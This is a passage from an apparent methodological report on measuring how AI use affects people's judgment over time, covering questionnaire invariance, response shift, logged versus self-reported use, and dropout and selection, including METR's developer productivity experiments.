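Longer studies have had mixed results. Van de Velde and colleagues found that their three scales for stress, exhaustion and mood kept their measurement properties over six months. Among the earlier studies they list, a stress questionnaire reached scalar invariance over two years, but a burnout questionnaire given to Italian hospital staff over 16 months of the COVID-19 pandemic did not. So a scale can measure the same thing over a long interval, although an upheaval in people's circumstances might change what it measures.

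Some questionnaires about technology have also failed tests of whether scores mean the same thing at every wave. Xu (2026), in *Within-person reciprocal processes between AI feedback literacy and agentic engagement*, measured how well Chinese undergraduates could judge and use feedback from AI, three times in one semester. Requiring equal intercepts lowered the CFI by .017, and the scale passed only after Xu let two intercepts vary. In *Smartphone Dependence, Sleep Quality, and Suicidal Ideation Across Adolescence*, a study with six yearly waves, the CFI fell by .054 when the researchers required equal loadings. Six items behaved differently in the fourth year only. The adolescents were also growing up, so this doesn't show that changes in phones caused the problem. In *Autonomous enhancement or emotional depletion*, however, measures of AI use and of employees' sense of self-determination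 passed at all four waves, and the largest fall in CFI was .009.

### Response shift

A response shift is a change in people's answers caused by a change in their standards or their understanding of the question, rather than in their capacity. It is likely in surveys about AI because the word refers to different products from one year to the next. *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery* (2026) compiles answers from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. On a question about excitement versus concern over AI, the average was 2.27 in both November 2021 and August 2024. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so many respondents were probably thinking of voice assistants, recommendation algorithms or robots in 2021 and of chatbots by 2024. The identical averages might mean that opinion had not changed, or that people were about as excited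 and concerned about chatbots as they had been about the earlier technologies.

Better models can also make checking less necessary. Suppose a woman uses a model that gets 10 of every 100 answers wrong, and she checks half of the answers at random. If her checks always find the error, she accepts five wrong answers per 100. Three years later, her model gets one answer in 100 wrong and she checks only a tenth of them, so she accepts 0.9 wrong answers per 100. Her score on a questionnaire about verification would correctly fall, because she checks less. But that wouldn't show that her judgment had declined, because the same level of critical distance now requires less checking. In the measurement model, the item's intercept has dropped.

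People's standards for themselves change as well. A man who verifies one answer in twenty may call himself careful once all his colleagues have stopped verifying anything. A woman who learns how often chatbots invent references may realize she was never careful, and rate herself lower in the same year she starts to improve. The first change raises scores and the second lowers them, so researchers can't correct for them by adding a fixed amount to everyone's score.

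A test of invariance will miss some of these shifts. Suppose that all four items on a scale have a loading of 1, and that average scores on all four fall by 0.4. Either a fall of 0.4 in the trait or a fall of 0.4 in every intercept would produce this result, and the model with equal intercepts fits perfectly in both cases. The test can detect items that move differently from one another, but not a change of standards that affects them all equally.

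### When the questions change: a study of problematic AI use

Researchers sometimes change the questions themselves, often for good reasons. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) followed up 114 American adults a year after a five-week experiment on social and emotional AI use. To measure use that people find hard to control and that interferes with their lives, they adapted an 11-item scale that Yu and colleagues had developed for ChatGPT. They dropped two items that overlapped with another questionnaire in the survey, added one about becoming fully absorbed, replaced the four answer options with five, and averaged the answers instead of adding them up.

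Suh and colleagues warn that their scores are not directly comparable with those from the original scale. Their appendix gives the sums and averages for both studies, so we can also calculate where each average falls within its possible range.

| | Average sum (possible range) | Average per item | Position in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues, all ten items | 16.2 (10 to 50) | 1.62 | 15.5% |
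| Suh and colleagues, nine original items | 13.8 (9 to 45) | 1.53 | 13.3% |
| Yu and colleagues, 11 items | 15.9 (11 to 44) | 1.44 | 14.8% |

If these were two waves of one panel, the direction of change would depend on the scoring. Problematic use would be higher in Suh's sample by the average per item, but lower by the position in the range for the nine original items. Rescaling can't resolve this, because the five-point version has a neutral midpoint, while the four-point version forces undecided people to lean one way.

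The question about frequency of use also changed between waves of the same study. In 2024, people reported how often they used five platforms on a scale whose lowest option was "once a day or never". In 2025, they did so for 13 platforms on a scale from never (1) to several times a day (8). Someone who used AI once a day in both years would score 1 in 2024 and 7 in 2025, as would someone who went from never using it to using it once a day. Suh and colleagues rightly do not compare usage over time.

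Changes in scores can be hard to interpret even when the wording stays the same. The same participants answered an unchanged questionnaire on AI dependence in June 2024 and August 2025, and their average score rose from 6.01 to 6.87 on a scale from 5 to 20. Their positive and negative attitudes to AI both weakened over the same period, perhaps because AI had become ordinary to them. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate changes in the people from changes in the AI systems. This limitation also applies to the rise in dependence.

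### Repairing the comparison

If only a few items have changed, researchers can let those items differ between waves and keep the rest equal, which is called partial invariance. Xu did this for the two intercepts, and the smartphone study did it for the six items in the fourth year. According to Van de Velde and colleagues, simulations suggest that two stable items per trait can be enough for a valid comparison of averages. They also warn against using fit alone to choose which items may differ, because the resulting model partly fits noise in the sample.

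Even a well-fitting model can free the wrong items. Suppose again that all four loadings are 1. Average scores on two items fall by 0.4, and those on the other two stay the same. The trait could have stayed the same while the first two items' intercepts fell by 0.4, or the trait could have fallen by 0.4 while the other two items' intercepts rose by 0.4. Both explanations fit the averages perfectly. To choose between them, researchers need a reason to believe that particular items kept their meaning. Interviews in which people explain their answers at each wave could provide one.

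Lai (2021) adapts a method called alignment to studies of growth over time. Alignment allows small differences in all items and searches for a solution in which large differences are rare. Researchers therefore make fewer arbitrary decisions about which items to free, but the method still works best when most items are stable. If new models changed the meaning of three items out of four, alignment would probably treat the fourth as the exception.

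Researchers need to include anchor items, which they repeat word for word at every wave, from the beginning. The compilation of Pew surveys had too little repetition for a formal model of change. Of nine AI topics across four surveys, only two appeared in three surveys and the rest in two. When an item becomes obsolete, researchers can randomly give half of the participants the old version and half the new one for a single wave. If the new version averages 0.3 points higher, they can attribute roughly that much of any later rise to the wording.

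Vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented people, can help show whether participants' standards have changed. Participants might read about Marta, who asks a chatbot to draft letters to clients and checks one figure in each, then rate her carefulness and their own from 1 to 5. Suppose a man gives Marta a 2 and himself a 3 in the first year, and gives both a 3 in the third. Marta's higher rating suggests that his standards have fallen, and since his own rating did not rise with hers, he has probably become less careful. This assumes that he applies the same standard to both of them and that Marta's behaviour represents the same level of care in both years. The second assumption is doubtful with AI, because checking one figure may be careless with an unreliable chatbot but adequate with a better one. The description should therefore state how often Marta's chatbot makes mistakes and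 how serious the consequences of a mistake would be for her.

Another approach is to ask people to rate their earlier selves by their present standards. Suppose a student rates her checking at 4 both before and after a course on AI errors, but after the course rates her earlier self at 2. The two-point difference may be a better estimate of her improvement than the zero from the original ratings. However, people tend to fill in their memories with what they expect to have happened. Students who believe that AI harms critical thinking, as most did in the RAND survey, may remember themselves as sharper than they were, and their retrospective ratings would then show a decline even if there had been none. These ratings are best used to supplement the original ones.

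Researchers can also write items that name no technology. A need for cognition item about preferring complex problems, for example, doesn't depend on which chatbot a person uses. At the other extreme, the questionnaire in *Evolution of University Students' AI Dependency and Creativity* asks students whether their ability to solve complex problems has declined without the help of AI. The item asks them to judge both the change and its connection to AI, which the study itself should determine. It also has no fixed starting point for the comparison. If a student's ability fell in the first year and then stayed low, she might agree at the second wave but disagree at the third because it had not fallen further, which would look like recovery.

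General items can miss changes in how people treat AI. Someone may examine newspaper articles carefully but accept whatever her assistant writes, so a question about checking sources in general could fail to show that she has become less critical of AI. Even "complex problems" may come to mean something else to people who delegate all the simple ones. A panel should include both general and AI-specific items, but give most weight to tasks such as finding planted errors, where participants' opinions of themselves don't affect the score. The tasks need anchors too, since an error that was typical of chatbots in one year may look strange a few years later.

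### When the capacity itself changes

Insisting on invariance could also hide the effect researchers are looking for. Learning sometimes reorganizes an ability as well as increasing it. A beginner may check an AI's facts without understanding how the model works, while for an experienced user the two go together, because she knows where models fail and therefore what to check. In that case, the relations between items should change. A researcher who dropped or freed every item that functioned differently across waves might remove evidence of real development or decline.

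For example, *Dynamic Latent Class Structural Equation Modeling* (Faleh, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) discusses a questionnaire on the working alliance between psychotherapy patients and their therapists, which covers agreement on goals, agreement on tasks, and the personal bond. Earlier research by Flückiger and colleagues found that patients' answers followed these three dimensions at first, but in later sessions most patients answered as if there were only one. A patient who has come to trust her therapist may well stop distinguishing between the parts of their relationship. Under the usual rules, the scale would fail even configural invariance, though that failure might be the study's most interesting result.

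A failed test doesn't prove a questionnaire is bad, as the objection says, but the scores still can't simply be compared. If a trait had three parts in the first year and one in the fourth, a half-point difference in scores doesn't measure a change in any single quantity. Researchers should then report the change in structure itself. They can do this with the method Faleh and colleagues explain, which allows each person's structure to change at any session and estimates when it changed.

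Researchers would still have to find out why the structure changed. Answers also merge into one dimension when people get bored and tick the same number all the way down the page, and Faleh and colleagues mention a study that used the same kind of model to identify inattentive respondents. In a panel of AI users, performance could help to distinguish learning from boredom. If heavy users' answers about checking and understanding merged while they caught more planted errors and could explain how they found them, the merger would probably reflect learning. If they caught fewer errors and finished the questionnaire in half the time, boredom would be a better explanation.

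## Measuring AI use: phone records from adolescents

We would learn little about AI from a panel study that recorded people's AI use inaccurately, even if its tests of judgment were perfect. Most studies rely on people's own reports of how much they use it. Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth*, instead used records from the phones and tablets of 6,488 Americans aged 4 to 17. Most of the young people who used AI apps spent almost no time on them, while a few spent hours a day.

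### Eleven seconds a day

The children's parents had installed Aura, a commercial monitoring app. Its keyboard registers typing in each app, and for ChatGPT the researchers also used network traffic data. The records run from September 2024 to April 2025 and cover an average of 141 days per child.

In that time, 2,072 of the children (31.9%) used a generative AI app. The share rose with age, from 9.4% at ages 8 and 9 to 50.4% at ages 15 to 17. Among users, the mean was 2.37 minutes a day, but the median was 0.18 minutes (about 11 seconds) a day, or roughly 25 minutes over the whole period. The heaviest user averaged almost three hours a day.

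The article's abstract puts the heaviest users at over 40 minutes a day. This figure comes from the point three standard deviations above the mean for weekend days (2.71 + 3 × 13.57 = 43.4 minutes). For all days together, the same calculation gives 34 minutes. The article doesn't report how many children were above either point.

The recorded times are low partly because they mainly cover active typing. If a girl types a question in ten seconds and studies the answer for ten minutes, the records may include only the ten seconds. The records also leave out voice input and anything done in a browser, so they miss most AI use on laptops and school computers. They don't cover AI built into other software, such as search engines, because the researchers counted only apps whose main purpose is generative AI. Maheux and colleagues suspect that young people use AI for homework more in browsers and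 for companionship more in phone apps. If so, the records miss much of the use that is most likely to affect how well students think unaided.

### Few heavy users in a general sample

We estimate that about 1% of users, or some 20 to 25 children, used AI for more than 30 minutes a day. That is roughly one in 300 of the whole sample. The estimate assumes that use followed a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of use follows a bell curve. The published quartiles are close to those of such a distribution, and one with the same median and spread would have a mean of about 2.3 minutes, very near the actual 2.37. At this rate, researchers would have to record more than 100,000 young people to find 400 such heavy users. Heavy use is probably more common among office workers, and more common now than in early 2025, but a general sample will still contain few people at the extreme.

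A panel therefore has to oversample heavy users, meaning that it invites a larger share of them than of everyone else. Suppose researchers screen 50,000 people and find 500 heavy users. They invite all 500, along with 500 of the other 49,500. Each of the lighter users then stands for 99 people. If heavy users average 60 on a test and lighter users 66, the plain average of the panel is 63, but the weighted average, which describes the population, is 65.9. The screening should cover several weeks, because people picked for one unusually busy week will seem to cut down afterwards. (Heavy users who decline to join are a separate problem.)

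There is no agreed threshold for heavy use. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) required participants to report using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, for a trial in which 625 users gave up AI for either one day or two weeks. A cutoff of three standard deviations above the mean is a poor choice because the heaviest users inflate the standard deviation. A relative cutoff, such as the top tenth, rises as everyone's use grows. A panel should set an absolute threshold at the start and keep the exact amounts of use so that other researchers can apply a different threshold.

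### What people report and what logs contain

Asking people about their use is much cheaper than logging it, but they are bad at estimating it. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, pooled 66 comparisons of self-reported and logged media use, mostly of phones and social media before chatbots were common. The average correlation was .38. The average report came within 5% of the average log in only three of 49 comparisons. It was too high in 23 and too low in 23, so researchers can't correct self-reports by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

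The newer comparisons for AI suggest which uses people leave out, though they don't provide an equivalent correlation. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, a master's thesis (Voncken, 2025), compared 24 people's survey answers with 24 donated ChatGPT histories, without matching individuals. The amount of use was roughly similar, but the histories contained far more one-line prompts than people described. The similar amounts are only mildly reassuring, because two groups can have the same average even when most individual estimates are wrong.

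People seem especially likely not to report having AI do the work itself. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, 46% of students with AI access said they had used it to explain concepts, compared with 56% in the logs. For drafting text, the figures were 17% and 29%. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (*LLMs as Oracles*, 2026) collected 140,000 prompts from 52 people and found that participants underestimated how often they asked AI for judgments and decisions on personal questions. A survey would therefore miss much of the delegation that matters most for judgment and autonomy.

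Self-reports and records differed even more among workers on Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found that 11% of surveyed workers admitted ever using AI to help with a study, while the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 other workers showed that 68% had done so. All of the donors used ChatGPT at least weekly, compared with about 63% of the survey sample. But even if only those weekly users had ever used AI on a study, and at the same rate as the donors, about 43% of the survey sample (0.63 × 68%) would have done so. The donors' experience may explain part of the remaining gap, since they averaged about 1,700 submissions each.

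Forgetting may account for more of the underreporting than shame does. A version of the question that hid individual answers raised the reported figure only to 14%, which was not a reliable difference. AI help appeared in just 1% of the donors' submissions, and someone who used it twice in three years could easily forget.

Shame may play a larger part among students. *Underreporting of AI use*, a study of 338 university students, attributes much of the disagreement between surveys to people's wish to look good. About 60% of the students said they used AI, but they estimated that 90% of their peers did, according to the University of Chicago. The Hechinger Report points out that the students may also have overestimated their peers' use. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, an interviewer suggested that employees might instead exaggerate their use to please employers,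 and Alex Imas, one of the researchers, agreed that context matters.

### How reporting errors distort the result

Random errors make a real association look weaker. Let reported use be true use plus an error, and suppose the error is unrelated both to true use and to judgment. The error then adds to the spread of reported use without adding anything to its link with judgment, so

correlation of reported use with judgment = (correlation of reported use with true use) × (correlation of true use with judgment)

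If reported use correlates .38 with true use, a true correlation of −.20 would appear as −.076 (.38 × −.20). Researchers need about 190 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −.20, but about 1,360 for one of −.076. With 300 people, they would have about a one-in-four chance of detecting the weaker correlation, so finding nothing would be poor evidence that AI is harmless. The .38 figure may be slightly too low, because Parry and colleagues compared reports with logs, which also contain errors.

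Errors related to judgment are a bigger problem because they can shift the result in either direction. Careful thinkers might remember their AI use more completely and so report more of it, or they might be keener to seem independent and report less. When reported use correlates .38 with true use, errors make up about 86% of the variation in reports (1 − 0.38²). Their correlation with judgment, multiplied by √0.86 (about 0.93), is therefore added to the result. The table still assumes that errors are unrelated to true use.

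| True correlation of AI use with judgment | Correlation of reporting errors with judgment | Correlation the study finds |
|---|---|---|
| −.20 | 0 | −.08 |
| −.20 | +.10 | +.02 |
| −.20 | −.10 | −.17 |
| 0 | −.10 | −.09 |

A correlation of just .10 between errors and judgment is enough to hide a real harm or create a false appearance of one, and a larger sample doesn't correct this.

Parry and colleagues leave open whether errors in reported media use are random, but they cite a study in which people's inaccuracy depended on their well-being. The same problem could affect surveys such as *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026). *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) reports that, in donated histories, people with more symptoms of depression held 14.2% of their conversations late at night, compared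 with 9.7% for others. If people remember late-night conversations less well, depression would affect the error in their reported use as well as the use itself.

In a panel, reporting errors can also change between waves. Two weeks after the trial by Zhao and colleagues ended, people who had given up AI for two weeks reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on it than the control group did, but their ChatGPT logs showed no reliable difference. They may have cut down on other AI services, and only 326 people shared their logs, so a real reduction could have gone undetected. But because they had just been paid to give up AI, they may also have believed, or wanted to believe, that they were using it less. A school's new rule on AI could similarly affect what its students report.

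### Why minutes are a poor dose

Even a perfectly accurate record of minutes spent using AI would be a crude measure of exposure, because it wouldn't show what kind of help the AI gave. The best evidence that this matters is still the high-school experiment with GPT-4 tutors, in which the effect depended on whether the tutor gave hints or solutions.

Contractor and Reyes provide weaker evidence for the same point. The students who had AI do the work, and whose essays improved only temporarily, spent just 15% less time on the assignment than those who used it mainly for explanations. However, the students who had AI do the work made up only 9% of AI users in the October 2026 version of the study, probably about six students. An earlier version put the share at 32%, so the result also depends on how researchers categorize the students.

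In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, giving up AI reduced loneliness more in people who had had an account for longer, but the reduction did not depend on how much time they normally spent on AI each day. This result concerns loneliness, not judgment. Participants also reported their own daily times, so random error could have hidden a modest relation between daily use and the reduction.

An invented example shows how far minutes can mislead.

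| | Active minutes | What AI did | Tried first? | Checked the output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | 40 | Criticized her draft | Yes | Yes, against her sources |
| Jonas | 2 | Wrote his whole report | No | No |
| Kira | 3 | Produced a market analysis while she slept | Wrote an outline | Checked 3 of 20 figures |

Ida is the heavy user if researchers measure only time, although she did most of the thinking herself. Kira used an agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks on its own. Neither her three minutes of typing nor the agent's eight hours of work is a good measure of how much thinking she handed over. Time will become even less informative as more people use agents. It is still worth recording as a rough guide to what AI displaces, such as sleep or reading.

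A better record would show what the person delegated, whether she tried the task first, and whether she checked the output. Researchers running a panel study could then define a heavy user as someone who hands AI a substantial task on most working days over three months. They also need to know how many similar tasks each person did without AI. Someone who delegates 20 reports out of 25 gets much less practice than someone who delegates 20 out of 200.

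Researchers already have methods for parts of this record. Cheng and colleagues sort prompts by whether people ask AI to decide for them or to help them plan. *RelianceScope* (2026) is a method for studying students who program with a chatbot. It combines chat messages with snapshots of students' code and copy-and-paste records to show what students did before asking and after receiving an answer. Coders agreed 83.6% of the time on how students sought help, but only 71.6% of the time on how they used the response. Checking an answer is probably the hardest part to observe, because people may do it in a book or in their heads.

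### Four sources of data

No single source provides the whole record.

| Source | Accuracy | Privacy | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device logs | Good for timing, but with gaps in coverage | Poor if they store typing | High if researchers run the software |
| Donated chat histories | Good for content, but usually from one service | Good if people's own computers do the counting | High |
| Diaries | Can cover trying first and checking, but rely on honesty and effort | People choose what to reveal | High |
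| Company data | The most complete for one service | Depends on the company | Low |

Device logs can be very intrusive. Parents had agreed to Aura's terms, which allow research with anonymized data, but neither they nor the children consented to this particular study. A follow-up, *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026), analysed what 3,363 young people had typed to chatbots. Five of the eight researchers on the original study worked for Aura. Researchers can collect some data themselves. Zhao and colleagues used their own browser extension to block AI services and detect when people used ChatGPT anyway.

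Data donation relies on people's ability to download their own chat histories, which European law guarantees. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used this right to collect histories for research. A history records exact times and wording, but only for one service. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of donated histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, notes that they do not include use of AI inside WhatsApp or search engines. Of the 408 donors in the study by Sehgal and colleagues, 76.5% also used other AI services more than once a month.

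Many people also refuse to donate. Sehgal and colleagues used histories from an earlier study in which only 767 of 2,884 eligible people donated. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the 237 donors had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more to them than non-donors had, but the article is inconsistent on whether they were also heavier users. More people might take part if the method were more private. For *GPTFootprint* (2025), participants ran a program that counted their queries and reported only the totals, so nobody else saw their conversations.

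Diaries can include information that no log contains, but people may fill them in badly. In *A study of GenAI usage by Design Students* (2026), some journals were detailed and others generic, and the students wrote them for a course in which they would be assessed.

AI companies can see everything that happens on their own service. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), researchers linked survey answers to users' accounts and used software to label the conversations. Another team used an AI model to sort nearly a million ChatGPT messages by purpose (Harvard, 2025). But the company decides who gets such access and could withdraw it halfway through a panel study. Outsiders also can't easily check the results.

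Donated histories and short diaries would work well together. At each wave, participants could run a program on their own computers that counts delegated tasks and sends researchers only the totals. The program could also show them a few random conversations from the past week and ask whether they had tried the task themselves first and how they had checked the answer. Researchers should not show participants their overall results until the panel ends. When Cheng and colleagues showed participants their results, many were dissatisfied and planned to use AI differently.

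## Who agrees to take part and who stays: METR's developer experiments

Accurate records of AI use are little help if the heaviest users refuse to be tested without AI. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when it repeated an experiment on programmers. The programmers it recruited in early 2025 agreed to work without AI on about half of their tasks, but many others refused later that year. METR was measuring speed rather than judgment, but a panel study of judgment would also have to ask heavy users to work without AI.

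### From 19% slower to 18% faster

In the first experiment, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers submitted real tasks from these projects, such as bugs to fix, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

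Few people seem to have left because of the ban on AI. The researchers chose about 20 of the 51 programmers who expressed interest, and the several who dropped out early did so for reasons unrelated to the ban. Participants earned $150 an hour. They failed to finish seven tasks without AI and six with it, and the slowdown with AI was 21% among programmers who finished everything.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment that began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks. Ten of its 57 participants were from the original group.

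| | Programmers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimates in the table go from a slowdown to a speedup as AI improved, but they don't establish a real reversal. Both of the later intervals include zero. The 19% slowdown also comes from all 16 original programmers, while the 18% speedup comes from only the ten who returned, so a fair comparison would use the same ten people in both periods. METR thinks AI probably did speed programmers up more by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

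### Refusals, withheld tasks and unfinished work

METR is cautious mainly because more programmers declined to take part, as they didn't want to do half their work without AI. One participant compared working the old way to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Its interviews suggest that higher expectations of AI deterred people more than the pay cut did, but because both changed at once, nobody can say how much each contributed.

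According to METR (2026), 30% to 50% of the programmers who did take part said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. This had happened on a smaller scale in the first experiment. Ruby, who took part in it, writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI.

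Some programmers also left tasks unfinished when they drew the no-AI condition, and one finished none of them.

People who refuse to join or who withhold a task do so before the random draw, so the comparison between tasks with and without AI is still fair, but it describes a narrower set of people and tasks. Unfinished tasks drop out after the draw, which can make the comparison unfair. If programmers abandon the hardest tasks only when they have no AI, the remaining no-AI tasks will be easier than the tasks with AI, and AI will look less useful than it is.

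METR argues that all this probably made its estimates of the speedup too low. That depends on whether AI would have helped more with the missing tasks. Programmers are poor judges of how much AI helps them, but they do seem to know which tasks it helps with most. In the first experiment, AI caused no slowdown on the tasks where they had predicted the largest time savings. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found a similar pattern in the second experiment. AI cut the time by about 12% on tasks where programmers had expected to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the others. TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because higher cutoffs gave larger differences, so the true gap may be smaller.

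The speedup across the whole sample was 6%, and TFD also estimated what it might have been with the missing work included. If half of the relevant tasks and programmers were missing, and AI helped them about as much as it helped the most favourable cases in the data, the speedup would be about 20%. TFD warns that this estimate can't really correct for selection, because the missing tasks left no data. Still, it shows that an assumption about missing participants can matter more than all the data from those who took part. By July 2026, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, was writing that programmers' preference for AI had ruled out a randomized trial.

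### The same refusals in a test of judgment

Refusals are in one respect a greater risk for a panel study of judgment than for METR's experiments. METR's participants could use AI for about half of their tasks, but participants in a panel study must take a test without AI and retake it at every wave. The people most reluctant to do this may be the ones whose judgment has changed most.

They may also be capable people who find unaided work tedious. METR's programmers were experienced, and those who refused mostly seem to have thought that working without AI wasted their time. A programmer like that might do very well on a test of judgment. So METR could make a good guess at the direction of its error, but researchers studying judgment often could not.

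Suppose, though, that the most dependent users lose judgment and then leave the study. In a hypothetical panel, 100 heavy users take a test without AI help, scored from 0 to 100, and 30 of them refuse to retake it a year later.

| | People | Wave 1 average | Wave 2 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most dependent, left | 30 | 60 | 48 (not measured) |
| Most dependent, stayed | 10 | 60 | 56 |
| Less dependent, all stayed | 60 | 70 | 68 |
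| Everyone | 100 | 66 | 60.8 |
| Average that researchers see | | 66 | 66.3 |

Every group declined, and the true average fell by 5.2 points, but the average of the people tested rose slightly. A researcher who compared the tested people's average at the start and end would conclude that heavy AI use had done no harm.

Comparing only people who took both tests is better. The 70 who stayed had averaged 68.6 at the first wave, so their average fell by 2.3 points. But this still misses more than half of the decline, because the people who stayed declined least.

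### What statistical corrections can repair

Weighting uses the people who stayed to represent similar people who left. If the researchers recorded dependence at the first wave, they can count each of the ten dependent users who stayed as four people, since there were originally 40. The estimated decline becomes 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.8 points, which is closer to the true decline but still only about half of it.

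Weighting fails here because it assumes that, among equally dependent people, those who left would have changed as much as those who stayed. Statisticians call scores "missing at random" when dropout depends only on things the researchers recorded. In the example, dependent users whose judgment fell by 12 points left, while those whose judgment fell by four stayed. Dropout therefore depended on the score that the researchers did not measure, which makes the missing scores "missing not at random". The researchers can't detect this from the recorded data, because they would have the same 70 pairs of scores if the 30 people who left had not declined at all.

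Multiple imputation replaces each missing score with several plausible values, predicted from information such as the person's earlier scores, logs of AI use and reasons for leaving. Researchers analyse each completed dataset separately and then combine the results, so differences between the results add to the stated uncertainty. Like weighting, the method usually assumes that scores are missing at random, so in this example it would also give about 2.8 points.

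Its main advantage is that researchers can vary the assumption, lowering the imputed scores by one point, then two, and so on, to see when their conclusion changes. Here, each extra point of decline among the 30 leavers adds 0.3 points to the average decline. If the leavers declined by eight points more than the dependent users who stayed, the estimate would rise by 2.4 points, to the true 5.2. Readers can then decide whether an eight-point gap is believable.

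Bounds require weaker assumptions. If all 30 leavers had scored 0 at the second wave, the average would be 46.4, and if all had scored 100, it would be 76.4. The true change therefore lies between a fall of 19.6 points and a rise of 10.4. This range is certain but nearly useless, and its width depends only on how many people are missing. If we assume that no leaver's score changed by more than 15 points, the range shrinks to between a fall of 6.1 and a rise of 2.9. If we also assume that no leaver improved, the average fell by at least 1.6 points. But a study meant to find out whether heavy users improve or decline shouldn't assume that without separate evidence.

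The most effective fix is to lose fewer people. If five people left instead of 30, even assuming a range from 0 to 100 for them would leave only five points of uncertainty. Studies often lose a much larger share of people than in this example. Talk2AI analysed only 29% of those who had registered for its four weekly sessions.

### Newcomers and three changing samples

Adding newcomers at later waves, known as a refreshment sample, can help to measure practice effects, restore the size of the panel and reveal a problem with dropout. If new heavy users averaged 61 at the second wave while returning participants averaged 66, the people who left may well have been weaker than those who stayed. But practice could explain part of this gap, and the newcomers may have taken up AI only recently. Researchers should therefore recruit newcomers who would already have qualified as heavy users at the first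 wave, and compare the two groups on tasks that neither has seen.

A refreshment sample can't show how any newcomer has changed, because newcomers have no earlier score. It also misses people who would refuse the test no matter when researchers asked. As a result, newcomers and returning participants might have very similar scores that don't reflect heavy users as a whole.

Mixing newcomers with returning participants causes further problems, as a small German pilot study shows. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology in three waves over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. At least 15 of the 36 people in the second wave must therefore have been new, and at least 13 of those 36 did not take part in the third.

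Women made up 48% of the first wave, 33% of the second and 61% of the third. Students made up 43% of the first wave and 61% of the second and third. Hümmer and colleagues present the changing mix as a way to capture a wider range of perspectives. It may do that, but it also makes change over time much harder to measure.

Their most striking result is that daily AI use rose from 52% (11 of 21 people) to 96% (22 of 23) in the third wave. The same figures could arise without anyone using AI more, if the 11 daily users stayed, the other ten left, and 11 more daily users and one occasional user joined. Use probably did rise, as it did in most places at the time, but we can't tell from the percentages by how much.

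Opinions on cheating are harder to interpret. The share who considered it cheating to use AI for an academic thesis fell from 67% to 39% and then rose to 70%. Hümmer and colleagues suggest that participants were uncertain for a time before returning to stricter standards. The same pattern could also appear if people with different opinions answered in each wave. The researchers would need to report how many people who took part in two waves changed their answer to distinguish these explanations.

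The pilot also included four mathematical problems with right answers, which is a strength. In the third wave, accuracy was 95% on the simplest problem and 48% on the most complex. This compares different problems, so it doesn't show whether anyone's ability changed over six months. Hümmer and colleagues describe the work as exploratory and acknowledge that it can't support causal claims. METR handled the same difficulty better by reporting returning and new programmers separately, because a single combined estimate would have mixed changes in AI's effect with changes in who took part.

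### Would METR's remedies work for judgment?

METR has proposed changes to its design, including shorter experiments, higher pay, fixed tasks and random assignment of people instead of tasks. How useful they are depends on whether a study measures judgment or speed.

Shorter sessions are the most promising option. A test of judgment might take two hours a year, which is a much smaller sacrifice than doing half of one's work without AI for weeks. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. At that rate, someone who earns $60 an hour would want about $35 extra for a two-hour test. This estimate is rough because the question was hypothetical, an AI model estimated the salaries, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. But it suggests that a panel could afford to compensate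 most people. However, a short test would reveal little about whether people would keep thinking through a long and tedious problem at work.

Higher pay should bring in people who are put off by the effort, but it will do less for someone who fears finding out that she can no longer write a report alone. Researchers can learn something about the people they are missing by varying the offer at random. Suppose they offer $50 to half of the invited heavy users and $150 to the other half. At $50, 40% accept and average 70 on the test. At $150, 60% accept and average 68. If everyone who would come for $50 would also come for $150, and the fee itself doesn't affect scores, the extra 20% must average (0.6 × 68 − 0.4 × 70) / 0.2 = 64. People who would refuse even $150 may well score lower still. To keep effort equal, researchers could pay everyone $150 once they arrive. They should also keep the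 fee steady between waves, or they will repeat METR's difficulty in separating the effect of a pay cut from that of a change in attitudes.

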